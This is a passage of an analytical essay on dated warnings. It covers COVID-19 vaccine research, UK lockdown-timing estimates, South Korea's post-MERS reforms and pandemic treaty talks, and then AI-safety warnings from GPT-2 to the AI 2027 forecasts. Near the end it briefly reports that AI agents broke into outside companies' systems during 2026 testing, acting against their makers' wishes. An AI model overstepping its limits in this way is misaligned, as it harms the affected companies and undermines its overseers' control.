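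Hussain Lalani and colleagues later estimated in the *BMJ* that American public agencies had spent about $337 million before 2020 on research that led to the messenger RNA vaccines. That is about 1% of the $31.9 billion total including pandemic spending, which mostly bought doses. A volunteer received the first trial injection on 16 March 2020, nine weeks after the sequence came out, and regulators authorised the first vaccines in December. Dinerstein writes that testing accounted for almost all of the wait. In Britain, Oxford researchers adapted a carrier virus they had already used in a MERS vaccine, partly with CEPI's money.

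Peter Hotez's team in Houston had made a SARS vaccine by 2016, but neither governments nor investors would fund human trials because SARS had disappeared. It was lucky that the pandemic virus belonged to a family that scientists had studied for 17 years. Britain had stockpiled antiviral drugs for flu, which did not work against COVID-19.

Ord's argument for leaving specialised work until later partly fits this history. Nobody could have designed a COVID-19 vaccine in 2015, but researchers could learn how coronaviruses enter cells and build a vaccine method that works for many viruses. This research was useful against a range of diseases, so it was more likely to help in the next pandemic than the flu drugs, which were a bet on one disease.

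### What a week's delay does

Governments had much less time once the virus was spreading. In an uncontrolled epidemic, the number of new infections grows by roughly the same proportion every day. If it doubles every *d* days, it multiplies by 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days.

If 1,000 people catch the virus today and daily infections double every three days, 4,000 people will catch it six days from now and about 5,000 the day after that. A week's delay therefore multiplies daily infections by 2^(7/3), or about five, and a two-week delay by about 25. If a government's measures work equally well whenever it imposes them, imposing them a week later makes the rest of the outbreak about five times as large.

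The three-day figure is an approximation, and estimates for Britain vary. *COVID-19 UK Lockdown Forecasts and R0* (Dropkin, 2020) estimated the early growth rate from registered deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) used confirmed cases in England. Neil Ferguson, who led the epidemic modellers at Imperial College London, gave an estimate for mid-March in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023).

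| Estimate | Days to double | Growth in one week |
|---|---|---|
| Three-day assumption | 3 | 5.0 times |
| Dropkin | 2.7 | 5.9 times |
| Arnold and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.8 times |
| Ferguson, in hindsight | 3.7 to 4.2 | 3.2 to 3.7 times |

Five times is therefore near the top of the range. Three to four times may be more accurate for March 2020, though even then a week mattered a great deal.

Deaths also lag behind infections, which makes waiting for proof especially dangerous. The first COVID-19 death in England that officials recorded at the time was on 5 March. If the virus killed about 1% of those it infected, one death implies that about 100 people caught it at roughly the same time as the person who died. If that was three weeks earlier and new infections doubled every four days, they would have risen from 100 to about 3,800 by the day of the death. If they doubled every three days,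 they would have reached 12,800. The real numbers were less regular because travellers kept bringing in new infections, but an official who waited for deaths to mount was seeing the epidemic as it had been about three weeks earlier.

Many officials waited to act. According to Dahl, intelligence officials told Trump on 23 January that "the good news was the virus did not appear that deadly". A Senate committee later found that CDC's surveillance missed at least half of the cases that entered the country in January and February. Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, almost two months after the first reported American case.

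British advisers lost time by checking one another's work. Ferguson's team published its first estimate of the share of infected people who die on 11 February. The government's modelling committee wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before it endorsed a figure, and Ferguson told the Covid inquiry that the committee did not report one until after 1 March. The committee had good reason to wait, since a single team can be wrong and early estimates of the 2009 flu virus's severity had been too high. But an epidemic that doubles every four days grows about 27-fold in the 19 days between those two dates. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the inquiry, called February 2020 a lost month, as Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* reported.

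### What an earlier lockdown might have changed in England

On 16 March 2020 the British government advised people to avoid unnecessary contact and asked households with symptoms to stay at home. It imposed a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. In November 2025, in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, Hallett concluded that the lockdown should have come a week earlier, and that about 23,000 fewer people would then have died in England by 1 July. She also found that the lockdown might have been shorter or unnecessary if the government had introduced the advisory measures sooner. She rejected the criticism that it was wrong to lock down on 23 March, because by then the government had no better choice.

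The 23,000 comes from a model by Ferguson's group. Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, divided the population of each of seven English regions by age, with separate groups for people who lived or worked in care homes. People in the model move from susceptible to infected, then to recovery, hospital or death. The team adjusted the model's settings until its results matched recorded deaths, hospital admissions, swab tests and blood tests. They could then rerun the simulated epidemic with a different lockdown date.

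| Lockdown | Estimated deaths in England by 1 July 2020 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| A week earlier | 25,600 | 15,900 to 38,400 |
| On 23 March | 48,600 | |
| A week later | 132,800 | 91,900 to 180,700 |

The range in the first row means that locking down a week earlier could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths. Ending the lockdown two weeks later would have prevented a further 8,300 by December, so in this model one extra week at the start prevented more deaths than two at the end. Knock and colleagues also noted that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also moved its autumn measures forward, because fewer people would have been immune.

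The halving of deaths is a smaller reduction than simple arithmetic suggests, given that infections were growing more than threefold a week. One likely reason is that, during the lockdown, the virus kept spreading in care homes, where about 28% of the deaths occurred.

The UK's statistics regulator objected to how the inquiry had presented the estimate of 23,000 fewer deaths. The inquiry's executive summary stated that modelling "has established" the reduction, which Humpherson (2026), in *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, wrote was too certain. He had also confirmed with Ferguson that the model moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, to 9 and 16 March, which is a bigger change than the summary described. Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, replied for the inquiry that "established" had been too definitive, but maintained that Hallett's conclusion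 rested on all the evidence, not on one model. Most of the witnesses who thought the lockdown came too late had favoured a week earlier, and the former health secretary, Matt Hancock, said three weeks, according to allAfrica's *Inquiry Says Covid Lockdowns Could Have Been Avoided*.

The most serious challenge is to the model itself. Knock and colleagues let the rate of transmission change direction only on certain dates, mostly those of government decisions, so the model tended to attribute any change in transmission to those decisions. Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, rebuilt the model so that the rate could follow the data more freely, and corrected two assumptions about how quickly the disease develops. In their version, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, was probably below 1 some days before the lockdown, which means infections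 were already falling. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, had reached a similar result from deaths alone. Wood and Wit concluded that there was "no sound basis" for using the model to calculate deaths under a different lockdown date.

Their result weakens the case for the lockdown more than the case for acting sooner. If infections were already falling by 23 March, the most likely cause is that people had cut their contacts in response to the voluntary measures and the news. Asking people to do so earlier might then have saved many lives without a lockdown, which Hallett also considered possible. Wood and Wit did not claim that lockdowns had no effect, and they pointed out that the economic damage from lockdowns can also shorten lives.

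Johnston (2026), in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, reported the objections of two other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They argued, fairly, that nobody can test the model's assumptions about how the public would have reacted to earlier restrictions. They also said, wrongly, that no scientific journal had published the modelling as a peer-reviewed study, but Knock and colleagues published it in *Science Translational Medicine* in 2021.

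An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) called the estimate "simply not credible". It cited a review which found that lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 deaths by about 3% on average, and a study which found that countries that acted earlier did not have fewer excess deaths. The 3% figure is an average across countries that locked down at very different stages, so it doesn't measure the effect of locking down a week earlier in a country where infections were growing rapidly. The second study is more relevant, but governments often acted sooner because they expected a worse epidemic, which makes early action look less effective than it was.

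Other modellers arrived at larger numbers. Arnold and colleagues made few assumptions about the disease and instead measured how fast confirmed cases grew. Cases rose by about 21% a day at first and by 6% a day once the voluntary measures took effect, then fell by 4% a day under lockdown. They estimated that introducing both sets of measures a week earlier would have prevented about 34,000 deaths by 1 June and cut the lockdown needed to bring cases down to the same level from 69 days to 35. They cite two other estimates, of 28,000 and 30,000 deaths prevented. All these calculations assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when far fewer had died. If they had not, the benefit would have been smaller.

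The evidence that an earlier lockdown would have saved lives is therefore much stronger than the evidence for how many it would have saved. In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, Hallett was more cautious than the executive summary, saying that the failure to lock down earlier "may have cost lives".

Ministers delayed again once they knew how the virus behaved, so ignorance does not fully explain the earlier delay either. Hallett found that in autumn 2020 the governments in London, Cardiff and Belfast again imposed restrictions too late or too weakly. Welsh ministers received advice on 5 October that they needed further measures, but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October. When a more contagious variant spread late that year, all four UK governments waited until infections had reached critical levels before acting.

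## After the outbreak: South Korea following MERS, and the world following COVID-19

South Korea was one of the few countries that could test large numbers of people for COVID-19 in February 2020. Its government had rewritten the country's disease laws after a much smaller MERS outbreak in 2015, while the public was still angry about how officials had handled it. COVID-19 gave governments everywhere a far bigger policy window. They agreed on new rules and set up new institutions, but left much of the costly and contentious work undone.

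### How MERS changed South Korean law

A businessman returned to South Korea from Bahrain on 4 May 2015 and then fell ill with MERS, a coronavirus disease. None of the three hospitals he visited suspected it, and he infected 28 people. In all, 186 people caught the disease and 38 died. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, reports that five patients caused 153 of the infections, and that one of the five caused 85.

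Doctors had no vaccine or drug for MERS. The outbreak ended because investigators found infected people, isolated them and quarantined about 17,000 of their contacts. Doctors and politicians concluded that slow diagnosis had been a central failure, since one unrecognised patient could infect dozens of others in a hospital.

On 1 July, eight weeks after the businessman landed, medical specialists at a round table called for an emergency approval rule modelled on American law. Parliament set up a special committee that month, which held nine hearings and summoned hospital directors to explain what had gone wrong. The government then adopted the rule, which let the head of the national disease agency, then called the KCDC, ask the drug regulator in an emergency to allow laboratories to use a new test without the usual review.

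The government also more than doubled its infectious disease budget, from $58 million in 2015 to $135 million in 2016. About half of the new budget went to research and development, including work on test kits, according to Lee's *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (2020).

Some of the South Korean reforms that people now praise came later. In *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, Shin and Ki (2026) sorted the legal changes by date, with help from experts who had worked on the legislation.

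| | After MERS | Only once COVID-19 had arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency approval | Test kits | Fast approval of other medical products |
| Outbreak investigators in the health ministry | 30 | 100 |
| Disease agency | Director chairs the national committee on infectious diseases | Independent of the ministry |
| Patients' movements | Officials must publish them during an outbreak | Officials must also remove details they no longer need |
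| Medical supplies | No change in the law | Duty to stockpile, export bans, advance purchase of vaccines |

Officials tried out the new system on smaller threats first. In August 2016 they used the emergency rule to approve kits for MERS and for Zika, a virus that infected only 14 people in the country that year. When MERS reached South Korea again in 2018, officials contained it, which *The Korean 3T Practice* attributes partly to investigating cases more thoroughly.

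### How fast the reforms worked in 2020

South Korea confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 20 January 2020. Health officials invited about 20 biotech companies to a meeting, shared what they knew about the virus and promised fast approval. A prototype test was ready within a week of the meeting. On 4 February, 15 days after the first case, the government approved the first kit, and a second on 12 February. Officials expected the early kits to be unreliable, so more than 100 laboratories cross-checked the results on patients' samples.

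The virus then spread rapidly in Daegu, and by late February the country had more than 800 new cases a day. South Korea had four approved test manufacturers by then, and it went on to test 15,000 to 20,000 people a day. The law on publishing patients' movements was already in force, so officials did not have to ask parliament for it during the emergency. The disease agency became independent only in September 2020, so its independence can't explain the early success.

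The United States also approved its first COVID-19 test on 4 February, under the law that South Korea had copied. By 25 February the US had tested 425 people and South Korea more than 35,000, roughly 500 times as many per capita. However, the outbreak in Daegu had given South Korean officials many more contacts to test.

Kim attributes the gap to the origins of the two laws. Congress passed the American law in 2004 after someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists, and officials used it mainly to plan how to distribute medicines quickly. One plan had postal workers delivering antibiotics to homes within 48 hours of an attack. South Korea wrote its law to help find infected people, and the law covered only medical devices such as test kits.

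The theory also fits the vaccine rollout, since the US authorised vaccines in December 2020 and South Korea did not start vaccinating until February 2021. But the American delay in testing also had more immediate causes. The first kits that CDC sent to state laboratories were faulty, and until the end of February 2020 regulators would not let hospitals use their own tests without prior approval. A law written for a different purpose may have made these avoidable mistakes more likely.

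Other advantages helped South Korea as well:

- **Memory.** People remembered MERS and were willing to follow health advice, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*.
- **Masks.** Many already wore them against air pollution, especially the dust that blows in each spring.
- **Earlier planning.** The disease agency had run a crisis division since 2007, which it set up after SARS.
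- **Industry.** The country had many small biotech companies that could make test kits, and the government had supported them partly for commercial reasons.

Most of these help explain why the virus spread slowly, and they probably account for some of South Korea's low death toll. By the end of 2023 the country had recorded about 59 deaths per 100,000 people, against roughly 340 in the US. But mask-wearing doesn't explain how South Korea approved a test kit in 15 days. The legal changes and a capable industry best explain the speed of testing, though how much they lowered the death toll is much less certain.

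The reforms had drawbacks and gaps too. Publishing patients' movements exposed their private lives, and parliament later had to add limits and an appeal procedure. The country also ran short of masks in 2020. When parliament amended the law during the pandemic, it gave legal protection to officials who bought vaccines still in development, which partly shields them from outcome bias.

### Money for the next pandemic

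In September 2021 the White House published a plan to transform America's defences against pandemics, with goals that included being able to design and approve a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a threat. President Joe Biden asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years in his March 2022 budget proposal. Congress did not approve the request. Agencies received some extra money through their ordinary annual budgets, but by a rough count it came to less than 1% of the amount he requested.

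The cost-loss calculation gives a rough value for the plan Congress turned down. The GPMB, the monitoring board that warned in 2019 that the world was unprepared, estimates that COVID-19 may cost the world more than $50 trillion in lost output between 2020 and 2030. If the US bore a quarter of a similar loss and the plan reduced the American share by a tenth, it would save $1.25 trillion in a pandemic. The plan would then be worth its cost if the probability of such a pandemic were above about 7%. Both fractions are guesses, and a sceptic could reasonably doubt that the agencies would have spent the money well.

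The world's main new source of money for preparedness is the Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank and WHO set up in 2022 to help poorer countries detect and contain outbreaks. It awarded over $1.2 billion in its first three rounds, and WHO credits it with attracting another $11 billion, according to PreventionWeb's *Six years after COVID-19's global alarm*. The money has supported 67 projects in 98 countries. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness needed about $10.5 billion more in international funding every year. The grants cover about 4% of that need over three years. Even if all $11 billion were new money, which is unlikely, the total would be below 40%.

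The US government, previously WHO's largest funder, has since left the organization, effective 22 January 2026, and dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency. The Trump administration also slashed funding for infectious disease research, according to Scientific American's *The world is more at risk of a pandemic now*. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 messenger RNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, more than American agencies had spent before 2020 on the research behind the COVID-19 vaccines. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that messenger RNA vaccines protect poorly against nose and throat infections.

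### New rules and a missing annex

Governments have made more progress on rules than on funding. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks. The amendments created an alert called a "pandemic emergency" for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. This addresses the confusion in 2009 between how widely the disease had spread and how severe it was. The amendments took effect in September 2025, but the United States rejected them.

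The larger project was a treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2025. They put off its hardest question to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would govern how countries share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and what they get in return. Countries can't sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

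Suppose a new virus appears in a poor country whose scientists publish its sequence within days. Companies elsewhere use the sequence to design a vaccine, and rich countries that ordered early receive the first doses. The country that shared the sequence may then wait a year or more for doses. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20% of their production in a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. The annex has to specify which companies this binds, and how.

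Richer countries want pathogens shared quickly, in some proposals with anonymous users, and have resisted making everyone who receives the data sign an enforceable contract. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developing countries reply that they would be handing over their data with no guarantee of getting vaccines. African governments have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that provides them, and that manufacturers get access only if they accept its terms and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

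Both sides can cite past cases. Scientists could start on a COVID-19 vaccine immediately in 2020 because anyone could download the virus's sequence, and access agreements might have slowed them down. But some countries will not share anything if they expect nothing in return. Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO in 2007 because it could not afford the vaccines that companies made from them. Governments took four years to negotiate an arrangement for flu, which has since secured more than 900 million vaccine doses for future flu pandemics. Such a bargain is therefore possible, but this one covers only flu viruses.

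Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex, and two more weeks of talks in November also ended without a text. They now aim to finish by May 2027. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that France's ambassador for global health, who had helped negotiators reach consensus on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the talks.

WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told the delegates, "The deadline is not May. The deadline is the next pandemic." *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a Rebel News article hostile to the treaty, quotes him. Unlike most of the climate deadlines, his has no date, so it can't pass without incident and embarrass him. The lack of a date also lets diplomats keep putting off the agreement.

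Governments found it much easier to agree on a non-binding text. In October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic preparedness, with only three countries voting against it (Cullinan, 2026: *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*).

### Whether the world is safer

In early 2026 WHO asked whether the world was better prepared than it had been six years earlier, and answered "yes and no". The gains it listed include the new rules, the Pandemic Fund, software that helps more than 110 countries spot outbreaks, wider genetic sequencing of viruses, and a centre in Cape Town that shares messenger RNA technology with poorer countries. WHO helped bring about most of these, so it was partly assessing its own work, but it also warned that the gains were fragile because governments were shifting money from health to defence.

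The GPMB was gloomier. In May 2026 it concluded that the world was not safer from pandemics, in GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026). It had studied the six international health emergencies that WHO declared over the past decade, and its main evidence was as follows:

- Vaccines for mpox, a viral disease that spreads mainly through close contact, took about two years or slightly longer to reach affected low-income countries. COVID-19 vaccines had taken 17 months.
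- International aid for health had fallen to levels last seen in 2009.
- WHO detected almost twice as many health emergencies in 2024 as in 2015.
- By 2024, measures of trust, civil liberties and political polarisation had not returned to their levels before COVID-19, as The Week's *Is the world becoming more vulnerable to future pandemics?* (2026) reports.

Of these measures, the fall in aid is the most direct evidence, since it affects what countries can do in the next outbreak. The rise in detected emergencies may partly reflect better detection, which would be a gain. The mpox comparison is more informative than it first appears, because a suitable vaccine already existed when the disease began to spread internationally in 2022, and the delay came from problems such as limited manufacturing, export restrictions and slow financing. But mpox killed far fewer people than COVID-19, so governments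 had less reason to hurry. In August 2026 Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, and its partners launched a global mpox vaccine stockpile that any country can use.

The board also focused that year on the damage from past emergencies. The trillions that COVID-19 cost show how bad that pandemic was, but they are little evidence of how well governments would handle another. Bell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Should Eminence Outweigh Evidence?*, had already criticised an earlier GPMB report as selective for emphasising the factors that raise the risk of outbreaks. They also noted that the board calls itself independent although WHO and the World Bank convene it. The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the board's: countries have better tools than in 2019, but less money to use them and weaker arrangements for sharing them.

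WHO had listed Ebola as a success because doctors now had vaccines and treatments and had contained recent outbreaks quickly. On 17 May 2026 it declared an international emergency over Ebola in central Africa, one of two outbreaks that tested those gains that month. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment, according to The National's *WHO warns world is not keeping up with risk of worse pandemic* (2026). Much of the progress since 2014 had been specific to a related virus, the one behind the West African epidemic.

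The other outbreak was of hantavirus, which people usually catch from rodents. It began on a cruise ship and had killed three of the people on board by late May. Jessica Justman, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, said the two outbreaks showed that infectious diseases "have not gone away". Her claim is rightly modest, because two outbreaks can't show whether the risk of a pandemic is rising.

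The GPMB asked governments to create a permanent body to monitor pandemic risk, since its own mandate ends in 2026. If governments do not replace the board, its end will be an example of lapsed attention to that risk.

### Why COVID-19 changed so little

In a March 2025 online forum post, *Has anyone done research on why Covid-19 didn't become a bigger warning*, Peter (2025) asked whether the pandemic had gone on too long or become too political, and noted that people in AI safety also place hopes in warning shots. The replies are personal opinions, but each can be compared with the dates.

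David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, blamed global health security organisations, which he thought were so busy trying to stop the virus that they did not look beyond it until around mid-2021. By the time anyone seriously considered a treaty, "the window had closed". He saw this as both a staff shortage and a failure of strategy.

The dates partly support him. More than twenty heads of government called for a treaty in March 2021, slightly earlier than his account suggests, but formal negotiations did not begin until 2022. By then vaccines had made the emergency feel less urgent in rich countries. His explanation works less well for the annex. Negotiators have had a draft and plenty of time since July 2025, but they are stuck because rich and poor countries want different things. An earlier start might have put more pressure on them to compromise but would not have removed the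 conflict.

It also fails to explain the American plan, which was ready in September 2021. Another contributor, Sanjay, had heard from people closer to the US government that officials were tired of the subject, having already spent enormous sums on COVID-19 while other priorities waited. This is second-hand, but it fits the timing, since Congress received the largest request just as most Americans were returning to normal life. The GPMB found the same pattern worldwide, with funding rising after a crisis and falling as people forget it, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*.

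Sanjay had not heard much about polarisation as a cause. He may be right about 2022, when Biden's party controlled both houses of Congress and still did not fund the plan, although its Senate majority was as thin as possible. Polarisation explains the reversals of 2025 and 2026 much better, because exhausted politicians decline to pay for something new, but they don't usually leave WHO or cancel vaccine research already under way.

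South Korea's experience suggests why a smaller outbreak may lead to more reform. MERS lasted months, so neither the government nor the public was worn out. The outbreak had an obvious cause, which the national government could fix without asking other countries. Specialists could call for emergency approval of tests eight weeks into the outbreak because they already had a model, a law allowing it that the United States had passed eleven years earlier after a different crisis.

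## Dated warnings about AI, 2019 to 2026

AI safety has a shorter record than climate advocacy or pandemic preparedness, but since 2019 people in the field have tied warnings to dates and to particular AI models. Critics often lump these warnings together, but they took several forms, and whether a warning failed depends on its form. A deadline is a last moment to act. A forecast gives a date or a range, ideally with a probability. A precaution means holding something back while people find out how dangerous it is, and may not involve a date.

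### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a small research company, announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly convincing paragraphs. It published only a much smaller version. In its announcement, quoted in FeedBagel's *OpenAI's GPT-2*, OpenAI cited "our concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure. Headline writers shortened this to "too dangerous to release", the phrase most people remember.

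Some researchers thought it wise to withhold the full GPT-2 model and others dismissed the precaution, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published an open letter asking OpenAI to release the model. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

GPT-2 did not produce the feared flood of fake news, so the warning was a false alarm, but it did little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the full model, which few of them urgently needed. OpenAI also avoided the main mistake of the 1976 swine flu programme, in which officials decided in one step both to make a vaccine and to give it to people. OpenAI released the model in stages, so it could look for harm before each step and change course. The lasting harm was to OpenAI's reputation, because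 critics have cited GPT-2 ever since as proof that AI companies exaggerate.

### The six-month pause

In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

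No company announced a pause in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk launched his own AI company in July. Some people who were more afraid of AI than the signatories also objected. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, declined to sign because he thought a six-month pause was far too little.

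"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, asked AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The six months were the length of the requested pause, not a prediction that disaster would strike by September 2023. That month passed without any visible change, as the signatories would have expected if the danger lay in later models. The request was still vulnerable to ridicule, since a reader who remembered only "six months" could easily mistake it for a countdown to disaster.

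It is harder to say whether the signatories acted too early. The US president issued an executive order on AI that October and Britain held an international safety summit in November, but ChatGPT had already drawn politicians' attention to AI, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. By September 2026 the heads of leading companies were asking for something similar. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). He added that this did not mean stopping.

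### AI 2027 and its moving dates

The best-known dated forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the group and wrote the scenario with Eli Lifland, a prize-winning forecaster, and others. In the scenario, AI systems take over writing software in early 2027, then take over AI research, and become far more capable than people by the end of the year. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

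None of the authors had 2027 as their median, the year by which such AI was as likely as not to have arrived. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a launch essay by a blogger who had worked on the text, presented the story as a fast case, around the 80th percentile. *AI 2027* used that year because it was the authors' mode, the most likely year. A mode can fall well before the median when a forecast has a long tail of later dates. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 10%, and later dates the remaining 40%, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is 2030.

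Over the next nine months the authors moved their dates later. They corrected errors in their first model and replaced it in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Several newspapers reported this as a climbdown. The Guardian's headline said that a leading expert had delayed his timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained that reporters had compared the old modal year with a new median, which made the shift look larger than it was. This was statistically correct, but the forecasters had put the modal year in the title of *AI 2027* and, as they admitted, had not reported their medians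 prominently. Climate campaigners had similarly turned the early end of a range into "12 years", but here the forecasters had picked the early date themselves.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, then moved its authors' median forecasts about a year and a half earlier. One reason was new data from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, on the models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how long this length takes to double from five and a half months to four.

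| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at nearly all mental work | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) moved their forecasts slightly earlier again and added a simpler method, based on estimates of how much AI was speeding up programmers at the leading companies and how quickly that gain was growing. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that companies would no longer need human programmers once they worked at 20 times normal speed. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four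 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028.

The projected date depends heavily on the inputs, as the carbon budget did. METR had measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thought these figures were too low. Starting from a speedup of 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to about May 2029, while a doubling time of three and a half months instead of five brings it forward to late 2027.

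Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own scenario, which few climate campaigners did for their deadlines. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the 21 months between the scenario's publication and the start of 2027 become 32, so AI would begin taking over coding in late 2027. The scenario had predicted a score of 85% on a standard coding test by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. By August, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at 70 to 90%.

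These grades are useful, but the authors marked their own work, and the result depends on what they count. Progress on coding time horizons was 1.04 times the predicted pace when they used a typical run of their original model, but 0.66 times when they used the curve they had published, which contained an error. Some of the story's political predictions also failed. As far as they knew, the Chinese government had not merged its companies' AI projects by mid-2026.

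### Other forecasters disagreed

Forecasters on Metaculus, which pools predictions from the public, moved the other way. In December 2024 their median date for the first general AI system was 2031. On 4 September 2026 a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noted that it was February 2033. The site's definition requires the system to assemble a complicated model car by controlling a robot, so better programming and mathematics alone would not bring the date much closer.

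The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported in June 2026 that its median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrives this century at all. Its definition excludes mainly physical jobs but requires an AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every other job. The gap between 2050 and the dates in AI 2027 is therefore mostly a real disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

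Forecasters erred in both directions over shorter periods too. In a survey about 2025, they predicted a higher score on the coding test than any model achieved, but underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that the overestimate should not change forecasters' views much as a group. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict faster progress on tests, so the results give them slightly more reason to change their views.

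### Did AI safety cry wolf?

The charge that warnings about AI had proved wrong was most popular in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. In those narratives, he said, one model would improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, but the leading companies remained close together. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent human-level AI. The investor Sarah Guo compared the warnings to an apocalyptic panic that she said people had once felt about trains.

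In a March 2025 document on its approach to safety, OpenAI described the caution over GPT-2 as out of proportion to what the model could do. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the company's policy research when GPT-2 came out, asked what evidence showed that the caution was disproportionate given what people knew in 2019. He agreed that releasing the model at once would probably have been fine, but not that this would have made an immediate release responsible. He feared that OpenAI wanted to dismiss concerns as alarmist until critics had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

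Brundage's reply is sound, because judging the 2019 decision by its outcome is outcome bias. Sacks and Krishnan made a different mistake. The best-known fast scenario put the takeoff in 2027, so a disappointing model in August 2025 could make that scenario less likely but could not refute it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a milder version of the charge from within the field, and hers has held up better. Late in 2025 she worried that very aggressive forecasts were setting AI safety up for a boy-who-cried-wolf moment. Her concern was what people would think once the early dates passed.

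The critics' evidence weakened in 2026. That summer, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during testing, so AI acting against its makers' wishes was no longer hypothetical. In November, after an investigation inside the AI company Anthropic, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided the strongest evidence yet of faster progress. Scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

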